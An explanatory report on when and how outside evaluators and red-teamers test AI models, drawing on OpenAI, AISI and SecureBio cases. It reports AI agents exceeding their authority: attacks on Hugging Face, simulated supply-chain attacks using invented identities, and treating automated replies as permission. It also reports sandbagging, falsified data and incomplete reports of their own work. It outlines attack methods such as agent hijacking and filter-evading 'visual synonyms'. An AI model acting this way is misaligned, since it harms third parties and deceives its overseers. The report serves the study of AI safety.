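# Staged external evaluation and red-teaming of AI models: when outside review adds most

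## The stages of a model's life and the kinds of outside testing

AI developers test their models in rounds, before and after release. The developer's own staff usually run the early rounds. In later rounds, the developer may bring in external evaluators, people it does not employ, to test the model, its safeguards or the developer's own practices. Much of their work is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail, to find flaws before others do.

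The large AI companies now accept the principle of outside evaluation, at least on paper. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document in September 2026 with a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The disagreements are about when outsiders should be brought in, how much they should see, who should pay them, and whether their findings justify the cost.

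### From training run to update

A test result reduces risk only if someone acts on it. A decision point is a moment when the developer chooses whether to continue, change course or stop, and a test result could alter that choice. The value of information is the expected improvement in that choice from knowing the result beforehand. Both depend on what the developer can still change and how difficult or expensive the change would be, which vary considerably over a model's life.

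The first stage is training. A model consists largely of weights, billions of numbers that the developer's software adjusts until the model predicts text well (pretraining) and then until it follows instructions, completes tasks and declines certain requests (post-training). The developer decides what data to use, which behaviour to reward and how much computing power to spend. These decisions are comparatively cheap to change before training starts, when the developer can exclude a category of dangerous material by editing the data. Removing the same knowledge from a finished model is much harder, and doing it thoroughly may mean paying to train the model again.

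During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at one moment. Testers can work on a checkpoint while the developer can still change the rest of the training, and the developer can return to it if a later phase goes badly. But a checkpoint may differ considerably from the final product. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, say that early versions without safeguards can inform the first rounds of post-training and give a picture of the underlying risk. They add that these versions are harder to use, generally do not show a model's full capabilities, and may yield findings that become obsolete once the developer improves the model or adds protections.

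Companies often use a new model internally well before releasing it to the public, for instance to write code. In this stage, called internal deployment, the developer decides which staff may use the model, which tools and networks it can reach, and how closely to monitor it. These permissions are easy to change, but the damage from a bad choice may be permanent, and an outside check timed to the public release comes too late to prevent it. A model inside a company can also do harm without being in everyday use. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives this incident as one of his two reasons for wanting slower progress. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* also notes that agents have attacked real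 companies during pre-release tests.

The release candidate is the version, with its safeguards, that the developer intends to release unless testing reveals a reason not to. At this stage the developer decides whether to release it, to whom, and with what protections. It may justify that decision with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Retraining the model from the start would severely delay the release. Another round of post-training is more practical, and filters, usage limits and the list of permitted customers are still easy to change. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before the developer decides. The retesting is easy to skip when time is short. If the developer changes the model after outside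 testers have finished, they will have tested a different version from the one the public gets.

Some models then go to a limited group of customers or testers. The developer watches how they use the model and decides whether to widen access. While the group is small, the developer can withdraw the model without disrupting many people. Withdrawal is more disruptive after public release. The developer can still add a filter or suspend the service if it runs the model on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of published weights. Ahmad and colleagues point out that only the released product fully represents the protections in production, including the enforcement of usage policies and the systems for detecting and responding to abuse. This makes the released product useful to test, but evaluators then learn about failures after users have already had access.

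Each update repeats the process on a smaller scale. A new tool or a longer memory can change what a product does even if the model's weights stay the same, so the developer has to decide whether earlier test results still apply. Holding back an update is usually much easier than withdrawing a product that people already rely on.

### Who tests, and what they can reach

The developer is the first party, a contractor working to the developer's instructions is a second party, and any other evaluator is a third party. External evaluation includes both contractors and third parties, so an external evaluator is not necessarily independent. Ahmad and colleagues describe how the experts OpenAI recruits for red-teaming generally receive instructions, an interface and a format for their findings, so many of them are closer to second parties than the word "external" suggests. METR, a Californian nonprofit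 that evaluates advanced models, is a common example of a third party. It accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access to their models and free use of them.

Actual arrangements do not always fit the scheme. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, while also saying that in the long run funding should come from pooled or government sources. Whether Accenture is a second or a third party depends on how freely it can choose what to investigate and publish its findings.

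Access to the model ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs, much as a customer does. With white-box access, the evaluator can also inspect the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. Ahmad and colleagues consider the simpler kinds of access enough for red-teaming a product, and suggest deeper access for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) and for drawing out a model's full capabilities.

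Neither term covers access to the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, under its newest agreements, OpenAI offers assessors source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with its researchers, as needed. An evaluator could have all the documents but not the model's weights, or the reverse.

Evaluators may test two kinds of safeguards. A model-level safeguard is behavior trained into the model, such as refusing to explain how to make a weapon. A system-level safeguard operates outside the model. A typical example is a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks forbidden exchanges. An evaluator who receives a half-finished model may be able to test its refusals but cannot test a classifier that the developer has not built yet.

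### Four kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. METR, for example, has estimated the "time horizons" of several of Anthropic's Claude models on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in about half of its attempts. A developer can use such results to judge how strong its protections need to be. If a model proves very capable at hacking or biology, the developer can make it refuse certain requests from the general public.

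Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure the results of such a measurement carry over beyond the specific settings of the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes this harder because it may change how the model behaves. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Mallen still thinks the evidence as a whole shows fairly strongly that current systems are not gaming their tasks in the service of some long-term goal.

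Red-teaming is more open-ended. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government institute, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites and software for its user. CAISI's team had early access and later attacked the released system. It found two security flaws and at first judged them useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. The team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. If the team had stopped at its first judgement, it would have reported two harmless bugs, so a red-teaming report that lists no serious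 flaws is hard to interpret without knowing who did the testing and for how long.

Safeguard testing checks only whether a particular protection holds. It often uses the methods of red-teaming, but with a target fixed in advance. Ahmad and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's DALL-E image generators, which had defences against requests for sexually explicit pictures. Outside testers got past them with "visual synonyms", descriptions of things that look like the forbidden content without naming it. Outside testing clearly helped in this case, because the testers found the weakness while it was still easy to fix and OpenAI strengthened the defences before it deployed the system.

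An audit examines the company's practices and may not involve running the model. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risks of its own models, Anthropic gave it unpublished evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. An auditor can start during training, before there is a finished model to test. However, the auditor depends on the company for much of the evidence, so a reader has to consider what the auditor didn't know to request.

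### How outside testing developed

The term "red team" dates from American military exercises of the early 1960s, in which the red side played the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists adopted the term, and AI developers borrowed it from them.

In 2022 OpenAI brought in outside experts to red-team DALL-E 2, and Ahmad and colleagues date the company's regular external red-teaming from that launch. OpenAI had already made preliminary risk assessments for GPT-3 and Codex. From GPT-4 onwards it described the red-teaming in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

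In 2023, the AI Village, a group at the DEF CON hacker convention, announced what it called the largest public red-teaming exercise for generative AI up to then (cited in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). Governments got involved the same year. Britain set up a taskforce in April and turned it into an AI Safety Institute in November, when the United States founded its own. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute. The American one became CAISI in 2025 and changed its name again in October 2026.

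These institutes had no general right to see unreleased models, so they negotiated access. The British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to major new models before and after public release, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports.

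The most recent step came after the attack on Hugging Face, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company on 12 September 2026 to embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access. Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner on 18 September, and OpenAI announced a pilot involving four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Several safety researchers consider the pilot much narrower than Altman's promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

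Each of these episodes led to a view about where outsiders contribute most. The oldest practice is to invite experts after the internal rounds, because they have knowledge that the developer's staff lack. Supporters of an independent check would focus on the release candidate, because that is the version people will use. Those who favour placing evaluators inside the company argue that the important choices, and some of the harm, come long before there is a release candidate. Those who would open the tests to a wide community expect many people with different backgrounds to find failures that any small team would miss.

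## Internal testing first, then invited experts

Supporters of bringing in experts after internal testing point out that staff and outside experts know different things. A developer's staff know what went into a model, what they trained it to do and how it scored on its first tests. An outside virologist starts without this knowledge but may recognise a dangerous answer that the staff would mistake for textbook material. Supporters would therefore have the staff set the first priorities and fix the simple faults, so that the virologist can spend her time on what remains.

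### The case for letting the staff go first

Few people can judge whether a model's advice on altering a virus would work, and fewer will be able to as models improve, because the judge has to know more. If one of these experts spends a week discovering that the model answers crude requests it should refuse, the developer has used scarce expert time on something an ordinary automated test could have shown. An outside result is most valuable when the staff would probably not have found it themselves, and a good internal round leaves mostly results of that kind for the experts to find.

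OpenAI works in roughly this order. Its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) says that internal teams set the first priorities from what they know about the model, and outside red-teamers later refine or widen them. Ahmad and colleagues give further reasons for starting internally. Internal red-teamers can tell outsiders where to look, and they can work on systems that the company cannot easily share for legal or commercial reasons. Every campaign also carries some risk of leaks, since testers may discover an attack that would help other people misuse the model. Testers with research or business interests of their own also gain a head start on their competitors.

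A weakness of internal testing is that staff may share blind spots with the colleagues who built the model. In a post on external testing, OpenAI gives protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason for using outside assessors. For example, OpenAI had done its own security testing of ChatGPT Agent, but CAISI's team still found two flaws and built an attack against it.

Developers that start with internal testing can still involve outsiders before the end. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a process in which internal teams assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, with a role for third parties in both stages. In a survey response, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. The defining feature of this view is that the developer runs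 the process and decides when each group comes in.

### How OpenAI runs a campaign

The November 2024 white paper by Ahmad and colleagues is the fullest public description of such a process, though OpenAI may well have changed details since then.

The staff begin with threat modelling, which means working out who might cause what harm, to whom, and how the model would help. They draw on early test results, problems with previous models and the ways people are likely to use the product. They then write questions for each area of testing. In cybersecurity, for instance, testers might ask where the model changes the speed, cost or skill that an attack requires. Outsiders can add their own questions once they start.

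The threat model guides the choice of testers. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, meaning attempts by a model to gain resources or influence. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it cared more about misleading pictures and bias, which call for different testers. By the time of the o1 models in 2024, OpenAI was also asking outsiders to test the ability to do AI research. Testers' languages, countries and professional backgrounds also matter. If a reliable benchmark already covers an area, staff may decide they don't need human testers for it.

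Next, the staff choose which version of the model the testers will see. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four.

| Version | What testers can learn from it | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | Early capabilities and underlying risks, in time to influence the first post-training | Hard to use; usually understates what the finished model can do; may need separate technical work to make it available |
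| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals work; what post-training has added to the model's capabilities | Safety differs from that of the eventual product |
| Before release, with model-level and system-level safeguards | Whether some of the protections around the model work as well | May lack policy enforcement and the systems for detecting and responding to abuse |
| After release | How the whole product holds up, including any connected tools | Users have already had access |

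Readers can easily misinterpret a test result if they don't know which version of the model produced it. In late 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI tested the model without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that this was a pre-release version and that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The two statements are compatible, because AISI measured what the model can do, and its result is no evidence either way on whether the public safeguards would stop an attacker.

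The testers also need an interface. API access lets them send large numbers of prompts automatically, while the consumer app shows them what a user would see. OpenAI has also built a platform where testers view several responses side by side and answer fixed questions about them. Testers receive written instructions that describe the model, its known limits, its existing safeguards and the priority areas for testing. When OpenAI is looking for unfamiliar risks, it keeps the instructions open-ended and lets testers explore. In more structured campaigns, it prescribes the subjects and the threat models.

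For each finding, testers typically record the prompt, the answer, the type of problem, and a severity rating with the reasons for it. Staff then compare each example with the company's policies. If no policy covers it, they have to decide whether to write one or change how the model behaves.

### Turning findings into automated tests

The last step makes the expense of human testers easier to justify, because once a person finds a failure, the company can check for it in every later version at little cost.

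Ahmad and colleagues explain how this worked for DALL-E 3. Testers had found gaps involving misleading images, pictures of self-harm, and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) that led to sexually explicit content. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on some of the testers' own. When a user asks for a picture, a language model rewrites the request before DALL-E 3 draws it. A classifier based on GPT-4 checked whether this language model had refused each bad request or rewritten it into an acceptable one.

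Sometimes a finding opens a new line of research. Testers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits. OpenAI's staff then studied whether GPT-4 could encrypt or compress a message so that another model could recover it. A test built only from earlier failures probably wouldn't have led them to that question.

That is also the main limitation of the automated tests. They are good at catching failures similar to known ones, but a high score is weak evidence about anything else. OpenAI's policies also determine what counts as a failure, so examples from outsiders who disagree with a policy will have little effect on the score.

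### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) acknowledges that OpenAI's choice of testers introduced biases, which probably affected how the testers understood particular risks and how they probed the model's politics and values. It also describes the work as early and qualitative, not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks.

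The campaign for GPT-4o was larger and more clearly staged. GPT-4o could listen and speak as well as read and write, so OpenAI's text tests did not cover much of what was new. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside red-teamers took part between early March and late June 2024. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them.

In the first phase, ten people tested an early checkpoint that took in text and audio and could answer in both. They could send only single prompts, with no follow-ups. In the second phase, 30 testers used checkpoints with early safeguards, and could also send images and hold longer conversations. In the third, 65 testers worked on later checkpoints and release candidates that could also produce images, and OpenAI used their findings to improve the safeguards further. Testers in these three phases used an internal tool.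 In the final phase, 65 testers used the last candidates through the voice mode of the iOS app, in real time and with video.

The last two of the four phases had 130 of the 170 places, though some people may have taken part more than once. This is roughly what the argument from scarcity recommends, with a few outsiders looking for large surprises early and most arriving when their findings are less likely to become obsolete. But the first ten were at work while the model was still in development, so even in this developer-run campaign, outsiders began before insiders had finished.

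The best-known finding was that GPT-4o occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI trained the model to use only a set of approved voices and added a classifier that stops the output if it detects a different one. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages.

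OpenAI also compared an early version of the model with the one it deployed. When the model should have refused to identify a speaker by voice, the early version refused 83% of the time and the deployed version 98%. When it should have complied, for example by naming the speaker of a famous quotation, the early version complied 70% of the time and the deployed version 83%. The compliance figures matter because a model can get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything. OpenAI does not say how much of the improvement came from the outside testers, and its own staff were testing at the same time.

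Many of the automated tests for GPT-4o were old text tests that OpenAI had converted to speech with a synthetic voice. OpenAI admits that these may not capture background noise, unusual intonation or people talking over each other. Testers holding real conversations on a phone were more likely to run into these conditions, so it is worth keeping some human testing late in the process even when the automated tests are extensive.

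### The testing of GPT-6.2

The outside testing of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, seems to have relied much more on specialist organisations. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card by the commentator thezvi, lists AISI and the security firm Irregular as testers for cyberattacks, and SecureBio, Sequitur Research and two invited experts for biology.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the biology tests at length. Sequitur Research asked the model to run a simulated laboratory project that would take several weeks in a real lab. The model had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and check its results, with no human help once the run had started. This is much more demanding than answering questions in a chat window. However, OpenAI said it had no threshold yet for a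 worrying result, so it is unclear what result would have changed the decision to release the model.

The two invited experts were leading figures in pandemic science. They used a version of the model without guardrails, in a secure environment, and tried to draw out sensitive ideas about existing and new biological threats. OpenAI told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. Their overall verdict was that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This result is reassuring about beginners, but it is weaker evidence of what a trained biologist could get from the model, because the experts were told not to prompt it like experts and their knowledge was useful mainly for judging the answers.

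Seven academics also helped without testing the model themselves. They supplied 21 unpublished experimental results from 2025 and 2026, which OpenAI used to test whether the model could predict which hypotheses an experiment would support. Because the results were unpublished, the model was unlikely to have seen them in training. This looks like an efficient use of outside experts, as it takes little of their time and gives the internal team data it could not have produced itself.

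The biology results conflicted. According to thezvi, scores on some of OpenAI's own tests fell slightly, SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses, and Sequitur found large improvements. Thezvi suspects sandbagging, meaning that a model performs below its real ability on a test. The evidence is thin because the tests measured different skills, and a model can improve at one while getting worse at another. But the suspicion is hard to dismiss, since OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had also written that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors.

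Sandbagging would be a particular problem when internal testing comes first. Staff use the early scores to decide where to assign the outside experts, so a misleadingly low score in biology could persuade them not to use biologists.

### A release that OpenAI called off

OpenAI has acted on a bad test result at least once when money was at stake, which critics of developer-run testing often doubt a company would do. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and use it in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, but it cancelled the release in late September (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). In testing, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had sometimes given inaccurate accounts of its own work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within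 its scope and authorization, or for how it told users what it had done. Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, based on an AFP report, gives the same explanation.

It is unclear whether outside testers contributed. Stanciuc mentions none and writes that the model failed OpenAI's own standards. This is weak evidence that the company acted alone, because OpenAI normally describes its outside testers in a model's system card, and a cancelled model may never get one.

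The decision shows that a developer's testing can stop a commercially important release, but not how often it would. OpenAI's agents had gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June and broken into Hugging Face in July, and Altman had just joined a call for slower AI development. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been unusually embarrassing that autumn. A company under less scrutiny, or further behind its competitors, might have decided differently.

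### Is it security theater?

In 2024 Michael Feffer and colleagues asked, in the title of a survey of red-teaming for generative AI, whether the practice was a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theater means measures that make people feel protected without protecting them much. They argued that red-teaming generally lacked structure and standardisation, and they offered a bank of questions that organisers should answer and document. OpenAI did not really dispute this, as Ahmad and colleagues cite the survey in OpenAI's own paper when they write that red-teaming alone is no panacea, and they thank Feffer for his advice.

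Red-teaming practice still varies widely. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions differed along thirteen dimensions. Some organisers told testers little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others gave them long lists of defined harms. Testers had anything from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two teams could therefore test the same system for the same kind of harm in very different ways.

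Feffer and colleagues then measured how much the instructions matter. They took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and AISI. They rewrote each for three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For physical harm, for example, the least detailed version named only the general category, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed named instructions for making a particular poison. A single AI attacker, using the same method throughout, produced 100 prompts from each version and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attacks in total.

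The vaguest and most specific descriptions of the risk led to more successful attacks than those in between, and short and long instructions led to more than medium-length ones. Instructions with examples of harm were associated with more successful attacks, and those with explicit definitions with fewer. The pattern also appeared when the researchers used a frontier model as both attacker and target.

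This does not show that human experts would respond in the same way. Language models are very sensitive to wording, as the researchers point out, and an experienced biologist may ignore an instruction she considers foolish. A high rate of successful attacks is also a poor measure of what a developer has learned, because a thousand successes may all exploit one weakness. Still, the experiment suggests that the instructions are not a neutral formality, and in a developer-run campaign the developer writes them.

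Feffer and colleagues conclude that organisers should publish, or at least describe, the instructions along with the results. OpenAI has moved some way towards this. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that assessments should disclose the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods for drawing out its capabilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. If companies follow this consistently, readers will be able to spot a narrow test, but they will not learn about tests that a company decided not to run.

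The charge of theater seems too strong as a general verdict, because testers found the imitation of users' voices and the gaps in DALL-E 3, and OpenAI built protections or tests in response. The more serious objection is that the developer chooses the scope, the version and what to publish, so outsiders see only the part of the process that the developer wants to show. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI published the pandemic experts' verdict but withheld their specific findings, because publication could draw attention to dangerous ideas. That reason is sensible, but it leaves the public having to trust OpenAI's selection from the experts' report.

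The developer also decides how bad a result has to be to stop a release. According to the system card, as thezvi quotes it, GPT-6.2 Astra and its companion model Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI released them anyway, less than two months after it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly for how that model reported its work. The newer models' lapses may have been milder, and OpenAI may have applied the same standard to both, but an outsider would need to see the standard and the GPT-6.1 results to know. Ahmad and colleagues write that red-teaming should be paired with thresholds set from outside and accountability for the risks it uncovers. Experts who work to the developer's instructions are badly placed to provide either.

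## Independent testing of the version about to be released

Another approach concentrates outside effort in the last weeks before release and gives it to an organisation that chooses its own methods, writes the instructions and decides what to measure. This partly answers the complaint about developer-run campaigns, though the developer still chooses which versions to hand over and whether to act on the results.

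### The case for the release candidate

The release candidate is much closer to what people will use than an early checkpoint is, so users would probably encounter a flaw that testers find in it.

The release decision also usually has a planned date, and an evaluator can say whether a finding supports release, restriction or delay. A worrying score halfway through training has less obvious consequences, because the developer can reasonably reply that the model isn't finished.

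If testing at this stage finds a problem, the developer can still adjust the post-training and the filters before the public gets the model. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, defended AISI's work on these grounds in December 2025. He wanted the institute to help developers find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems came into wide use.

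An outside body that tests successive models can also see trends that a single test would miss. Computer Weekly reported that AISI's red-teamers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many kinds of forbidden requests, had risen from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models.

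Testing the version about to be released comes too late to correct problems in the training data, and a developer with a launch date has a strong incentive to treat a finding as minor.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of one such assessment. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, received access on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October. On 6 November OpenAI supplied updated configurations of the launch candidate. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first had access.

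OpenAI suggested how to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods and reviewed its work against AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments. Its team gave the model difficult biology questions and long tasks to complete on its own, and its virologists also questioned the model by hand. On one test of virology knowledge, the model scored about 61%, roughly three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the human experts' 21.6%. On two other question sets, its scores fell. SecureBio saw no clear jump in biological capability. The scores exclude questions that the model refused, so they measure what it knows and are weak evidence of how much help a member of the public could get.

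The most important finding was about refusals. SecureBio tested several versions of the same checkpoint with different safeguards switched on, because a single refusal rate cannot show which safeguard caused the refusals. The results below are for one benchmark of hazardous requests.

| Configuration | What it can reveal | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| "Railfree": no biological safeguards in the model or around it | What the model could do if every protection failed | 0% |
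| System-level classifiers off, first version | Whether the model itself refuses | 2.1% |
| System-level classifiers off, updated version | Whether the repair worked | 100% |
| Full production safeguards, three configurations | What an ordinary user would experience | 100% |

Earlier pre-release checkpoints had refused every request on this benchmark even with the classifiers off, so 2.1% was a severe regression. In some cases the new model replaced the dangerous part of a request with something harmless and then helped. SecureBio acknowledges that this can reduce the direct risk but warns that the same help could apply to the harmful version. The model also had considerable ability in this area. Its railfree version scored 69.8% on the same benchmark, slightly below the 72.8% scored by GPT-6 Astra's railfree version.

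SecureBio reported the problem in its preliminary findings. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request with the classifiers off, and SecureBio confirmed this before release. The interim report left time to fix the model and retest it. If SecureBio had sent a single report on 13 November, OpenAI would have had four days to fix the model, leaving little time for an independent retest.

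The repair may have made no difference to most users, because the classifiers in all the configurations with production safeguards were already blocking every request. OpenAI restored a second layer of protection, which matters if an attacker gets past the classifiers with a jailbreak or if OpenAI switches them off for a trusted customer. How much risk this removed depends on how often either happens, which the benchmark did not measure.

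OpenAI knew which behaviour had failed, so a perfect score on the same benchmark is weaker evidence about other kinds of dangerous requests. OpenAI's staff might have noticed the regression on their own before launch. The repair fitted into the schedule, so the episode does not show what OpenAI would have done if SecureBio had found a problem that required a long delay.

The case also complicates the argument for testing what users will get. An evaluator who received only the finished product would have seen every request refused and missed the fault behind the refusals. But testing only the version with its classifiers off would not have shown that ordinary users were protected. OpenAI's biological filtering was off throughout SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so the assessment could provide a lot of evidence about the model's knowledge but none about whether the filtering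 worked. The wider set of configurations in October was a clear improvement.

An outside evaluator may also have to trust the developer about which version is the release candidate. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives its main results for a checkpoint "stated to be the representative launch candidate". The evaluator could check with little effort that the public received a similar model by repeating a small part of the tests after launch.

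### When outside and inside tests disagree

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described it as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. AISI had also tested the model before release, and the results it published on 28 September were much less favourable. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in only 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people use in their own products.

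OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how AISI set up the test. The model had to solve a difficult cybersecurity challenge after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of its commands, so it could not reach any real network. GPT-6 Astra sometimes went outside the challenge and attacked simulated open-source projects. It invented identities to deceive developers and made legitimate contributions to build trust before trying to get malicious code accepted.

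The model often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, according to Help Net Security. Asking is an improvement in one sense, but it offers little protection if the model treats almost any reply as approval.

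OpenAI's most similar test gave the opposite ranking. Its researchers took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden "flag". They planted a second copy of the flag in the surrounding test equipment, where it was easier to reach but off limits. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden equipment in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In another test, where models ran into warnings or access restrictions, GPT-6 Astra tried to get around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

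Both organisations switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks, so those cannot explain the conflict. But OpenAI tempted the model with a forbidden shortcut close to the assigned task, while AISI simulated an outside world with people the model could deceive. OpenAI built its test after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It says it did not train the model on similar traps, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks. AISI based its scenario on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects.

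The two headline figures also count different things. OpenAI counted substantial attacks whether or not they succeeded, while AISI's 29.2% counts only completed attacks. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so the gap between the two models may be partly due to GPT-6 Astra being more skilled at hacking. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since AISI also reported that GPT-6 Astra had a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activities in general.

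AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its result. GPT-6 Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had worked out that nobody could be hurt, the result would be much weaker evidence about its behaviour in the real world. However, in earlier incidents, models wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated and then acted. OpenAI's test had a similar weakness, because GPT-6 Astra often reasoned about whether the task was intentionally impossible.

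The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In an early count in OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. These figures are not directly comparable with the later 29.2%, but they suggest that much of the behaviour came from how the model interpreted an unclear limit.

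If respect for limits were a single trait, the model with more of it should have done better in both tests, so the disagreement counts against OpenAI's general claim. OpenAI's measurements could still be right, because GPT-6 Astra could be better at ignoring a nearby cheat and worse at leaving outsiders alone. Someone who saw only OpenAI's results would have been too confident, while someone who saw only AISI's might have concluded that the model was worse in every way. Researchers can now remove the differences between the tests one at a time, for instance by giving OpenAI's test a target outside the company.

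Outside evaluators sometimes agreed with OpenAI. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo declined to treat the low rate as substantial evidence of good alignment, because the model so often showed awareness of being tested and the testing period was short. On hacking ability, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports OpenAI's finding of a large increase. The success rate on Irregular's hard challenges rose from 17% to 39%. This agreement is more persuasive because Irregular used its own challenges, on real software and hardware.

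AISI's findings had no visible effect on the decision to release GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI included the early results in the system card but left them out of the launch announcement, as Gooding points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI did extend its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to outside customers' use of the model. Six days after the launch, it also expanded the card's warning that finding no failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

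### How government institutes test models

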